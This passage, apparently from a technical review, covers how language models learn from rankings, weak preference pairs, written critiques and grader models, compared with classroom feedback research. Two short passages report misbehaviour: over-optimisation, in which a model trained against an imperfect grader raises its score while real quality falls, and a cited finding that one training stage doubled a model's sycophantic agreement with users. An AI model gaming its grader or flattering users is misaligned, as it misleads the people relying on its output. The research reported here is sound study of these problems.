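InstructGPT, from 2022, is the classic example of training on rankings. OpenAI's contractors wrote demonstrations for most of about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers used these for SFT. The contractors also ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 other prompts. Four answers form 6 pairs and nine form 36, so the rankings contained roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs. The researchers trained a reward model on them, then ran RL on another 31,000 prompts that had no human demonstrations or rankings.

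The contractors preferred the answers of the RL models to those of SFT models of the same size. They even preferred an RL model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This shows that rankings can add a good deal to what a model has learned from demonstrations. It does not show that a ranking is more useful than a demonstration, because the RL models started from SFT and so learned from both.

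### What one label changes

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on preferences without a separate reward model. They begin with the formula for the ideal balance between earning reward and staying close to the reference model. For an answer A with reward r(A):

π(A) = π_ref(A) × exp(r(A) / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

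r(A) = β log [π(A) / π_ref(A)] + β log Z

Nobody can calculate Z, because that would require a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and Z is the same for both, so it cancels:

r(preferred) − r(rejected) = β log [π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] = βΔ

Putting this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives 1 / [1 + exp(−βΔ)] as the probability that a person prefers the preferred answer. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. The effect of one pair on the model is then

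change in parameters ∝ w × [(direction that makes the preferred answer more probable) − (direction that makes the rejected answer more probable)]

where w = 1 / [1 + exp(βΔ)]. At the start of training Δ is 0 and w is 0.5. Once βΔ reaches 2, w has fallen to 0.12, so pairs that the model already orders correctly have little further effect.

An answer's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so the same w applies to every token in both answers. If an annotator compares two summaries of 48 tokens each, the choice affects how training adjusts 96 token probabilities. The annotator supplies at most one bit, and the opposite choice would reverse the sign of all 96 adjustments.

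Some of these adjustments cancel. Suppose both summaries begin "The water will be off on Tuesday from 9 to 1", and only one then mentions Friday's deadline. The tokens in the shared opening have the same probabilities in both answers, so their adjustments are equal and opposite, and training affects the answers only from the point where they diverge. In this respect, DPO resembles looking for differences, while the students in the case-comparison experiments learned most from looking for similarities.

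### Why do such small labels work so well?

The simplest explanation is that comparisons are cheap, so developers can collect many of them. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, spent nothing on human annotation. They took existing chatbot conversations and had a language model sort users' replies by how satisfied they seemed. Only about 1% of replies expressed clear approval and 17% a complaint, but the conversations still yielded 186,000 usable labels. A reward model trained on them performed about as well as ones trained on conventional preference pairs.

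This reward model improved with more labels. It also improved when the same number of labels came from ten times as many users. A reward model pools many people's judgements, so one person's quirks matter less. Having many labels did not make up for every error, however. Some users had complained when the chatbot rightly refused a request, and Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such labels, about 0.3% of the total. A smaller version of the reward model favoured the right refusal in 90.4% of test cases with the corrections and 28.5% without them.

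Once trained, a reward model can also score any number of new answers, as InstructGPT's did for answers to 31,000 unlabelled prompts, which seems to make each label more useful. But training against a reward model for too long leads to over-optimisation. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) asked in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* why training a reward model first should help at all, since by the data-processing inequality this step can only lose information.

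The explanation their tests supported most was that judging is easier to learn than writing. A judge of summaries for the teacher with ten yes-or-no wishes needs to learn only those wishes, or 10 bits. A writer that learned separately what to include in the summaries of 1,000 letters would have to get 10,000 choices right. Training a reward model finds the simple rule first, and RL then looks only for writers that do well by that rule. DPO could in principle reach the same result, but it searches directly among the writers, so it may need more data.

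Swamy and colleagues tested this on summaries, using the same human comparisons with and without a reward model. Training on new summaries scored by the reward model worked better than training directly on the comparisons. The advantage disappeared when the summaries had to be two words long, which makes writing about as easy as judging. It also disappeared when summaries were judged by their overlap with a particular reference text, which makes judging about as hard as writing. These tests support the explanation for summaries, but the gap between judging and writing may be smaller on other tasks.

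Another explanation is that the pretrained model already has most of the skill, and the labels only make it use that skill more often. Rankings depend on existing skill more than demonstrations do, as the cold start in mathematics showed. If this explanation is right, preferences should be able to improve a model even when both answers in every pair are worse than the model's own.

### Learning from two worse answers

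*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes and tests the idea that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers, the "delta", even if SFT on the better answer would make the model worse.

Their simplest experiment used the number of bold section headings as a stand-in for quality. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters normally wrote 5.9 headings per answer. After SFT on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was ranked above one with two, it wrote 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. When the ranking was reversed, the number fell to 1.1, and when both answers had three headings, it hardly changed. The pairs showed which direction to move in but not where to stop. Similarly, a reward model trained on comparisons has no score at which an answer is good enough.

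They then applied the idea to Tülu 3, an openly documented model with 8 billion parameters. Its developers had used large models to write the answers and GPT-4o to judge them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts, about 271,000 of them, but had a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model write all the preferred answers and a 1.5-billion-parameter one write all the rejected ones. The larger model's answer always counted as better, with no person or model judging the pairs. This rule agreed with GPT-4o's judgement 80.5% of the time.

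| Preference data for Tülu 3 (after SFT) | Preferred model's own average | Tülu 3's average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original data, judged by GPT-4o | | 63.0 |

On some tasks, the preferred models were stronger than their average scores suggest. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the larger Qwen model scored 63.1, while Tülu 3 scored 31.2 before preference fine-tuning and 42.6 after it. Part of that gain could have come from imitating better answers. Imitation is a less likely explanation for the gain in school mathematics, where the larger Llama model scored 75.7, just below Tülu 3's 76.0, and training on the Llama pairs still raised Tülu 3 to 81.5.

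Geng and colleagues prove a version of the result for logistic regression, a simple method of sorting items into two classes. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and α is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the correct one, so a perfect model has α = 1. The student learns to prefer the labels of one teacher to those of a worse one. It improves if

(α_better − α_worse) × (1 − α_student²) > α_student × (overlap of errors)

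The overlap measures how far the difference between the teachers' mistakes points in the same direction as the student's mistakes. In a space with many dimensions, it is usually close to zero because unrelated directions are nearly at right angles. Suppose the teachers classify 67% and 60% of items correctly (α = 0.5 and 0.3) and the student 80% (α = 0.8). The left side is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, so the student can learn from the two worse teachers if the overlap is less than 0.09. For a student that is right 90% of the time, the left side falls to about 0.02. Training for too long also harms the student, because it eventually picks up the teachers' mistakes.

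### Replies to delta learning

Geng and colleagues found that pairs with a larger gap in quality generally produced larger gains, up to about half a point on GPT-4o's five-point scale. But Tülu 3 got worse when it was trained to prefer a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. The researchers suspect that training it to reject answers much better than its own taught it to avoid good behaviour.

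*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the preferred answer limits what DPO can achieve, and that the rejected answer often matters less. The bold headings and the school mathematics results show that a model can still exceed the preferred answers it trains on. The quality of those answers still matters, since the gain was smallest when the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote them.

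Later experiments have had mixed results. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), training on pairs from a single combination of Qwen models changed average scores by between −1.0 and +1.6 points, even when the preferred model was more than fifty times the size of the other. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate set of parameter changes on each of three model combinations and then merged them. This improved an 8-billion-parameter model by 6.8 points on reasoning tasks, 2.1 more than the best single combination did. Training on all the pairs together worked less well than training on the best combination alone.

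*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that weak pairs also help models that reason at length. In one experiment, the researchers paired solutions from a single model according to whether the final answers were right. Training on each combination raised accuracy in mathematics from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when the preferred solution was wrong and the rejected one right. Lee and colleagues conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. But that doesn't easily explain the gain from the reversed pairs, because wrong solutions are unlikely to be better reasoned on average. Some of the gain may come from training on pairs of solutions, regardless of which one is preferred. This can't explain every gain from delta learning, though, because Geng and colleagues' reversed pairs lowered scores.

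Developers have already adopted the method. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes combining delta-learning pairs with pairs judged by GPT, because each improved different skills. The preferred answers came from a 32-billion-parameter model, so the 7-billion-parameter Olmo was not learning from two answers worse than its own. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that this stage of training more than doubled how often the smaller model sycophantically agreed with users.

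### Little per label, much in total

As classroom research predicts, a single label teaches a model little. In the DITTO experiments, 500 comparisons could not match four demonstrations of a person's writing style. Geng and colleagues' best result was a gain of 6.2 points from about 271,000 pairs, or roughly 0.02 points per thousand pairs.

The prediction is wrong if it means that rankings can't teach a model much in total. Education research never tested this, because no classroom experiment has given a pupil hundreds of thousands of comparisons, let alone comparisons that include both answers. Butler's finding that a grade cancels the benefit of a comment also should not carry over to models, if the reason is that grades make pupils think about their standing.

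How much a model learns from each pair also depends on which pairs a developer chooses. Lee and colleagues had a language model rate the reasoning in 16,500 pairs of solutions and kept the 5,000 with the largest differences in quality. Training on those 5,000 worked at least as well as training on all 16,500. The most reliable guide for choosing pairs was how logically each step followed from the one before, which a written critique could describe but a preference label alone does not.

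## Do written critiques teach a model more than scores or demonstrations?

If models learn as students do, they should learn most from critiques that explain their errors, less from corrected answers, and least from scores. Most experiments that test this prediction are from 2025 and 2026. They use mathematics, programming and logic puzzles, and in nearly all the experiments the critiques come from another model or an automatic check.

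### What people's critiques showed

The earliest of these experiments used human critics. In 2022, Scheurer and colleagues wrote about 100 critiques of summaries and ran supervised fine-tuning on the revised versions. This was enough to bring a version of GPT-3 to roughly human level at summarising.

Their larger 2023 study allows a fairly direct comparison of critiques with demonstrations, because the same annotators wrote both and spent about the same time on each. SFT on the revisions worked better than SFT on the annotators' own summaries. Results improved further when a reward model trained on the annotators' comparisons picked the best of many summaries.

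The critiques may not explain all of the revisions' advantage over the human summaries. A capable model wrote the revisions, and a program chose the best of five, while each human summary was a single draft. The revisions were also closer to what a model would write, and SFT on familiar text tends to do less damage. The human summaries could have done worse because of their unfamiliar wording, even if they contained just as much information about what makes a good summary.

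Later researchers mostly replaced the human critics for practical reasons. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* that human feedback is expensive and varies in quality and style. They simulated it with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model.

### From a critique to a better first attempt

Users normally want a good answer straight away, without a critic in the conversation, so Song and colleagues measured how much critiques during training improved a model's first attempts. They trained Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, using critiques from the much larger Qwen3, with 235 billion. Qwen3 was asked to write a critique of under 200 words, with concrete hints and a final verdict on whether the attempt was correct. Llama's revision could not mention the attempt or the critique. An automatic check scored both the attempt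 and the revision, except in creative writing, where a model scored them.

Song and colleagues tried two ways of using critiques to improve a model's first attempts. One, self-distillation, also made bad revisions less likely. The other, feedback modelling, trained Llama to predict the critique word by word from the problem and the attempt, while ordinary RL continued on both the attempt and the revision.

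| Test of first attempts | Before training | Scores alone | Critiques with ordinary RL | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Shortest Path | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| MATH500 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
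| Stories (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

The first three rows are puzzles. In Knights and Knaves, for example, the model has to work out from several people's statements which of them are lying. MATH500 contains 500 competition problems, and AIME is an American mathematics exam with 30 problems a year in this benchmark.

Both methods beat scores alone on every row, but the gains varied widely between tests. They more than doubled accuracy on Knights and Knaves and added two and four percentage points on MATH500. Song and colleagues suggest that feedback speeds up learning most when the test resembles the training problems. The same program generated the training and test puzzles for Knights and Knaves, whereas the mathematics tests came from different collections than the training problems.

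A critique also gives the model a second try, which might help regardless of what the critique contains. To check this, Song and colleagues replaced each critique with one sentence stating whether the previous answer was correct. Self-distillation did worse with this sentence than with full critiques on both MATH500 and Knights and Knaves, so the second try can't account for the whole gain.

They also tested a method close to the older recipe, adding an SFT loss on correct revisions only, and it did worse than self-distillation. They attribute this to the older recipe discarding failed revisions, which self-distillation also uses to teach the model what to avoid.

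### Why a better second attempt may not improve the first

On most tasks, Llama's first attempts were about as good after ordinary RL with critiques as after training on scores alone (fourth column of the table).

This is because when a revision earns a reward, RL raises its probability given the problem, the first attempt and the critique, but doesn't directly raise its probability given the problem alone. The same parameters produce both attempts, so some of the improvement can carry over to first attempts, and on Binary Matrix nearly all of it did. Song and colleagues don't explain this exception. Llama initially solved only about one in a thousand of these puzzles, so revisions may have provided successes that it would hardly ever have reached on its own.

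Self-distillation removes the attempt and the critique from the prompt when it updates the model. This creates a statistical problem, because the model wrote the revision with their help and might have been very unlikely to write it without them. The standard correction multiplies each update by the ratio of the two probabilities. On AIME problems, the average logarithm of this ratio over a whole answer was 142, or a factor of more than 10⁶¹. Weights that large would make training unstable, so Song and colleagues left out the correction and accepted some bias.

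### Rereading an answer with the feedback in view

Another way to use feedback avoids revisions altogether. In self-distillation policy optimisation, which Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, a program calculates the probability of each token in the model's original answer twice, once with only the question in the prompt and once with the feedback added. The difference determines how training treats the token:

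weight of a token = log [p(token | question, feedback, earlier tokens) / p(token | question, earlier tokens)]

In one of their examples, the task is to write a short Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes `range(1, n + 1)`. The feedback is "Don't include n." If the model gave "+ 1" a probability of 0.9 before the feedback and 0.1 after it, the weight is log(0.1 / 0.9) = −2.2, so training makes "+ 1" less likely. The word "range" is as probable as before, so its weight is zero. RL on a score of 0 would have lowered the probability of both. The method also calculates weights for the most likely alternatives at each position, so the model learns what it could have written instead.

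Self-distillation does not involve a stronger model. In the programming experiments, the feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests, plus a correct program if another of the model's attempts at the same problem had passed. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters started at 27.9% accuracy on 131 contest problems. RL on scores raised this to 41.2%, while self-distillation raised it to 48.8% and needed only a quarter as many attempts as RL to reach 41.2%. The feedback tests were a random half of the tests used to measure final accuracy, so these figures measure progress on problems the model had practised.

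Hübotter and colleagues then varied the feedback and measured accuracy after 60 steps of training:

| Feedback in the prompt | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Error messages and failed tests | 39.9% |
| A correct program by the same model | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, and the original attempt | 44.5% |

This order resembles the one found in classrooms. A correct program is correct-answer feedback, and adding information about what went wrong makes it more like explanatory feedback, which worked best. On its own, information about the error was the least useful, as hints were for students. Showing the original attempt again made results worse, apparently because it led the model to return to its first approach.

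Some of the advantage over scores comes from giving each token its own weight. When Hübotter and colleagues replaced the token weights with their average over the answer, the method did worse but still beat RL trained on scores, so the content of the feedback helped even without separate weights for each token.

The method depends on the model being able to make sense of feedback. Its advantage over scores grew with the size of the Qwen3 models, and it did worse than scores with an older Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters. Hattie and Timperley similarly argued that students gain little from feedback on material they don't understand at all.

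Capable models can make progress even when the feedback doesn't immediately lead to a solution. Hübotter and colleagues ran the method separately on programming problems that the model almost never solved. On the nine hardest, the method found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53% of runs, compared with 42% for repeated sampling without feedback and 36% for keeping the feedback in a long conversation. For most of the hard problems in this experiment, a single round of feedback had produced no correct answers.

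### Can imitating a better teacher make a model worse?

The model with feedback in its prompt acts as a teacher for the same model without the feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) proves that a student can get worse as it moves towards a better teacher.

Their proof uses a choice between an excellent answer, a mediocre one and a bad one. The numbers below illustrate the same effect.

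| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | Student after a log-ratio step | Student after a mixing step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 10% | 50% | 14% | 14% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 60% | 1% | 48% | 54% |
| Bad | 0 | 30% | 49% | 38% | 32% |
| Average reward | | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

The teacher is better than the student on average, but it also gives the bad answer more often. The log-ratio step is an idealised update for the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, one of the losses that Hübotter and colleagues describe. It multiplies each of the student's probabilities by the ratio (teacher / student) raised to a small power, here 0.1, then rescales them to add up to 100%. The teacher almost never gives the mediocre answer, so the ratio for that answer is tiny and the step greatly reduces its probability. Much of that probability goes to the bad answer, and the average reward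 falls from 0.40 to 0.38.

Agrawal and colleagues propose a different loss in a method they call DistIL:

loss at each position = −Σ p_teacher(token) × log p_student(token)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. A small idealised step on this loss mixes a little of the teacher's distribution into the student's. If the teacher's distribution makes up a tenth of the mixture, the average reward rises by a tenth of the gap between the student's average reward and the teacher's, to 0.41.

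They also found that the earlier method judges each token only by whether teacher and student disagree at that position. It can miss an early choice that looks harmless but leads to a part of the solution where the two disagree badly. DistIL adds the average later disagreement to the signal for each token, so that the model learns to avoid such choices.

The guarantee of improvement assumes an idealised update and a fixed set of partial answers. In real training the update is different and the answers keep changing, so the experiments are better evidence that the repair works in practice. On the programming problems, accuracy was 40.5% with scores, 46.7% with the earlier self-distillation method and 48.2% with DistIL. On science questions, where the only feedback was the model's own correct attempts, the same three methods averaged 71.1%, 73.0% and 76.1% with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3.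 In programming, most of the gain came from using feedback at all, and the better loss added less.

### Verdicts, answers and explanations compared

One experiment comes unusually close to the classroom comparison of right-or-wrong, correct-answer and explanatory feedback. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 4,000 mathematics problems with a method called Critique-GRPO. When all of a model's attempts at a problem fail, so that scores alone would teach it nothing, the model revises the attempts with the help of feedback. RL then trains it on the attempts and revisions together.

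The feedback was either a bare verdict ("The generated solution is incorrect"), the verdict with the correct final answer, or a step-by-step critique by another model, which was GPT-4o in the case of Qwen2.5. These are average accuracies on eight benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 53.2% |
| Scores alone (best version) | 42.7% | 64.5% |
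| Revision after a verdict | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| Revision after verdict and answer | 45.3% | 66.3% |
| Revision after a critique | 47.1% | 68.3% |

The order is the same for both models and matches what Van der Kleij and colleagues found for students. However, the gaps are small and depend heavily on the two smallest benchmarks. With Qwen2.5, training on critiques beat training on final answers by 1.8 points. Of these, 1.25 came from AIME, where the critique-trained model solved six of the 30 problems and the answer-trained model solved three. Critiques beat scores by 4.4 points, of which 3.6 came from AIME and another test with 40 problems. The differences on the six larger benchmarks are mostly a point or two.

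Zhang and colleagues also added their changes to ordinary RL one at a time. Loosening a constraint on how far training could move the model gained 1.5 points. Including one random revision per problem gained 0.6, and choosing better revisions gained another 0.7. The largest gain, 3.1 points, came from giving extra weight to words in the revisions to which the model had assigned low probability. This step depends on the critiques producing useful revisions, so we can't cleanly separate its effect from theirs. Still, the result suggests that critiques help little unless training makes the most of the unfamiliar parts of a revision.

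Longer critiques were no better. The average was 47.1% with critiques of about 680 tokens and 46.0% with critiques of about 2,080 tokens. Performance got worse when the researchers swapped "correct" and "incorrect" in the critiques, so the model was responding to their content and not just to the extra text.

### Critiques against demonstrations

A model can also learn to write critiques itself, as Wang and colleagues proposed in *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025). They used SFT to train a model to produce GPT-4o's critique when given a question and a flawed answer. They then tested the model on answering questions rather than critiquing answers. On average across six mathematics benchmarks, it scored 4 to 10% higher than models trained by SFT on demonstrations.

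Later comparisons have been less favourable to critique fine-tuning. When Zhang and colleagues used it as a baseline, it scored 34.8% against 33.0% for SFT on demonstrations with Qwen2.5, but 54.2% against 56.3% with Qwen3. Luo and colleagues tried it with short, general critiques from GPT-5-nano, and average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 27.0% before training to 9.1% after.

The length of the critiques probably explains part of this collapse. A model that learns to write detailed critiques also practises mathematics, because it has to work through the problem. A comment such as "Correct and clear; succinct and logically sound" contains no mathematics. Feedback modelling uses the same kind of loss but did well for Song and colleagues, perhaps because RL kept the model solving problems at the same time.

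In two studies, models trained on revisions did better than models trained on demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues compared SFT on correct revisions, which the model had written with the help of critiques, with SFT on expert solutions. SFT on revisions scored higher for both models they tested, at 35.2% against 33.0% and 59.5% against 56.3%. Scheurer and colleagues found the same for summaries, though in Zhang's study models supplied both the critiques and the demonstrations. RL on scores beat both kinds of SFT there by a wide margin, so the advantage of revisions over demonstrations doesn't imply an advantage over scores.

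Agrawal and colleagues used the same text as a demonstration and as feedback. They collected 738 very hard mathematics problems with reference solutions. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed to solve any of them in 512 attempts, so RL on scores had no correct answers to reward and left the model unchanged. The model's accuracy on AIME 2025 was 50.3% before training and 43.1% after SFT on the reference solutions. It was 55.3% when the solutions instead went into the teacher's prompt and DistIL trained the model on its own attempts. For the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 66.9% before training, 65.3% after SFT and 71.1% after DistIL.

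The solutions contained the same information in both cases, so the difference must come from how training used them. SFT trained the model to copy text unlike its own, while DistIL used the text to judge steps the model had chosen itself. A pupil who compares a sample answer with their own work does something similar to DistIL. Any feedback that is applied to the learner's own attempt may therefore share part of the advantage of critiques.

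### Does the critic give away the solution?

Many of these critics are far more capable than the models they teach, so they may reveal the solution. Song and colleagues give an example from Shortest Path, in which a model has to find its way across a grid. Llama had declared that no path existed, and the critique pointed out the mistake and then listed every square on the route. Another critique, of a long calculation, supplied the correct total. A third, for Knights and Knaves, identified circular reasoning and suggested testing assumptions, but didn't reveal who was lying.

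The first two critiques contain demonstrations. The control replaced critiques with a verdict, which removed both the solution and the explanation, so it can't show which of them helped. A clearer test would give one group critiques from the large Qwen model and train a second group on full solutions by the same model. Song and colleagues did not include the second group.

A critique that reveals the solution is still a fair test of the classroom prediction, because explanations for students often included the answer too. But it doesn't settle whether a developer should use critiques or demonstrations. A developer who already has a model that can solve the problems could ask it for demonstrations instead, while one training the strongest available model has no better critic.

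In other experiments, a much stronger critic was not necessary, which helps separate the value of critiques from the critic's ability. Hübotter and colleagues gained 7.6 points over scores without a stronger critic. Zhang and colleagues varied the critic for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. It averaged 48.0% with critiques from a model of the same size specially trained to write them, slightly above the 47.1% with GPT-4o and the 46.8% with Llama 3.1 at 405 billion parameters. Qwen3 reached 68.1% with its own critiques, almost the same as with another model's.

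Luo and colleagues held the critic constant and found almost no advantage for written critiques. Their method, the feedback-conditional policy, puts each critique in front of the question and trains the model to produce the answer that received it. At test time, the prompt begins with praise, and the model writes the kind of answer that would receive it. The model clearly learned what the critiques meant. On MATH500, it scored 68.5% when the prompt began with a favourable comment and 17.1% when it began with a comment that the answer was incoherent.

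GPT-5-nano supplied both the critiques for this method and the scores for a comparison run with ordinary RL. After further training on new answers, the feedback-conditional policy averaged 38.7% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 38.4% for RL on scores. This near tie is consistent with the larger gains elsewhere, because the critiques here were brief overall judgements and the model never used them to revise an answer. The result suggests that critiques need to be specific to beat scores, much as explanations helped students more than hints did.

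The same researchers had GPT-5-nano imitate the casual comments of ordinary users, such as "I have no idea what you were trying to say". Training on these comments raised the model's average score from 27.0% to 32.8%, compared with 35.3% for comments in the style of a professional reviewer. Real users may be less consistent than a model imitating them, and they can be wrong in ways that GPT-5-nano is not. So far, the experiments with human critics mainly support critiques for summaries, where most people can recognise an omission. They don't show whether people could write equally useful critiques of advanced mathematics, where finding the error may take as much skill as solving the problem.

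### Do the gains grow with difficulty?

Classroom research also predicts that explanations will have a larger advantage over correct answers when students must apply a method than when they must remember a fact. The experiments on models can test only part of this.

Critiques seem to help most with problems that a model can't yet solve. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5 revise its solutions to the roughly 29% of training problems that it still failed in four attempts after RL on scores. When the model was told only that its solution was wrong, it produced a correct revision for 7% of these problems. Adding the correct answer left the rate at 7%, while step-by-step critiques raised it to 55%. For these problems, knowing the answer without a method barely helped, as the fractions example would suggest. However, the critic was a stronger model and may have supplied the whole method.

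Hübotter and colleagues also report that self-distillation's advantage over training on scores was largest on medium and hard programming problems. On easy problems, the model succeeds often enough for scores to work, so critiques have less to add. The classroom prediction, though, is about the advantage of critiques over correct answers, which this comparison doesn't measure.

For that comparison, the best available figures are the separate benchmark results from Zhang and colleagues:

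| Benchmark | Qwen2.5: answer, then critique | Share of errors removed | Qwen3: answer, then critique | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 76.8%, 77.8% | 4% | 92.0%, 92.0% | 0% |
| OlympiadBench | 39.6%, 42.4% | 5% | 66.8%, 66.8% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0%, 20.0% | 11% | 56.7%, 63.3% | 15% |

For both models, critiques beat answers by the most on AIME, the hardest of the three tests, as the classroom research predicts. This holds both in percentage points and as a share of the remaining errors. But the AIME differences amount to three problems for one model and two for the other, so chance could easily have produced them.

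Song and colleagues' results suggest the opposite when critiques are compared with scores across tests. On Knights and Knaves, feedback modelling removed 81% of the errors that remained after training on scores. It removed 9% on MATH500 and 3% on AIME. The puzzles were also hard for Llama at the start, so initial difficulty can't explain the contrast. The similarity between training and test problems is a more likely cause. Students, too, may easily apply an explanation to the next exercise of the same type but struggle to use it in an examination.

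The prediction about facts has been tested even less. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the three kinds of feedback gave nearly identical results on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of broad knowledge and reasoning. Qwen2.5 scored 56.0% after verdicts, 54.9% after answers and 55.3% after critiques. This would be consistent with explanations helping only a little with remembering facts, but the training problems were all mathematics and taught the model few of the facts needed for MMLU-Pro. A proper test would teach models unfamiliar facts and methods in the same experiment, giving one group of models answers and the other critiques.

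## Do written reasons make a better grader than scores alone?

In most of these experiments, the critiques went to the model answering the questions. Critiques can also help train a reward model, or grader. Like an assistant learning to mark essays, a grader could learn from an expert's scores alone or from the comments that explain them.

### What students learn by judging

Teachers often have students assess one another's work, a practice known as peer assessment. Li, Xiong and colleagues pooled 58 studies of it and found that students who took part did 0.29 standard deviations better than those who didn't. The benefit was much larger when students had training in how to assess. Another meta-analysis, of 54 studies, found a similar effect of 0.31. In nearly all of those studies the students both gave and received feedback, so it is hard to know which of the two helped.

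Explicit criteria also seem to help. A rubric lists the criteria for a piece of work and describes strong and weak work on each one. A meta-analysis of 21 studies found that rubrics improved students' performance, with an effect size of 0.57, or about 0.45 after correcting for moderate publication bias. All the studies combined the rubric with self-assessment or peer assessment, so practice in judging may account for part of the gain.

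These results also suggest that **a grader model that learns an expert's reasons should judge new work better than one that learns only the expert's scores.** A score can have many explanations. If a grader sees only that the summary of the landlord's letter got 0, the reason could be the missing deadline, the missing hours or the length. A critique can identify the missing deadline as the reason.

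The classroom evidence for this is indirect, because it mostly concerns how well students do their own work, not how well they judge other people's. *Peer assessment in the digital age* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) is more relevant, and found an average correlation of 0.63 between students' and teachers' ratings of the same work. The correlation was higher when students wrote comments as well as scores, and when they had helped to develop the criteria. But these students were writing their own reasons, not learning a teacher's, so the result is better evidence for having a grader write its reasons before it gives a score than for training it on someone else's.

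### How training exploits a grader's mistakes

A grader that is accurate on a fixed set of answers can still train a model badly. Suppose a grader has learned to reward dates because good summaries tend to contain them. It correctly scores a summary that includes Friday's deadline above one that omits it. RL then makes dates more common, and the model starts adding unneeded ones, such as the dates of the letter and the last repair. The grader's scores keep rising while the summaries get worse.

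This is over-optimisation, where a model trained against an imperfect grader gets higher scores while its real quality falls. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Gao, Schulman and Hilton with studying it systematically in 2023. They found it both in RL and when a program picks the highest-scoring of many answers. A good test of a grader is therefore how much a model can improve by training against it before quality starts to fall.

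### An expert, a grader and a writer

Ye and Benton (2026) ran this test on two tasks in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. In the first, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, read a proposal for AI safety research and planned the best first experiment. The grader started as a copy of the model that did the writing. The expert was also a model, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Opus 4.5 for the plans. It wrote a detailed critique of each story or plan, then scored it from 0 to 100.

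Ye and Benton first trained the writers directly on the expert's scores, using up to roughly 100,000 samples. The stories improved by 39 points and the plans by 18. They took these gains as the maximum and measured every other method by

share of the gap recovered = (expert's score after training − score before) / (maximum score − score before)

A method that improved the stories by 31 points would recover 31/39, or about 80%.

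The most successful method fine-tuned the grader to reproduce the expert's whole critique and score. The writer trained against this grader for several hundred steps. The expert then critiqued a fresh batch of the writer's work, the grader learned from those critiques, and the writer resumed training. The table compares this method with others that only changed the grader's prompt. "Fewer" means fewer expert samples than direct training on the expert's scores required.

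| Grader | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Given only the expert's grading instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Given a rubric | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | about 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Given examples of the expert's grading for each task | about 35% | no improvement |
| Fine-tuned on critiques and scores, less data | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
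| Fine-tuned on critiques and scores, more data | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

Fine-tuning still needed a lot of feedback. The version that recovered the whole gap for stories started with 20,000 critiques and added 10,000 in each round, while the smallest version started with 3,000 and added 1,500. With too few critiques, fine-tuning lowered the grader's agreement with the expert.

Fresh critiques also mattered. When Ye and Benton restarted training from the original Qwen3, graders from the second and third rounds closed the whole gap, but the first-round grader, which had learned only from the original model's stories, did not.

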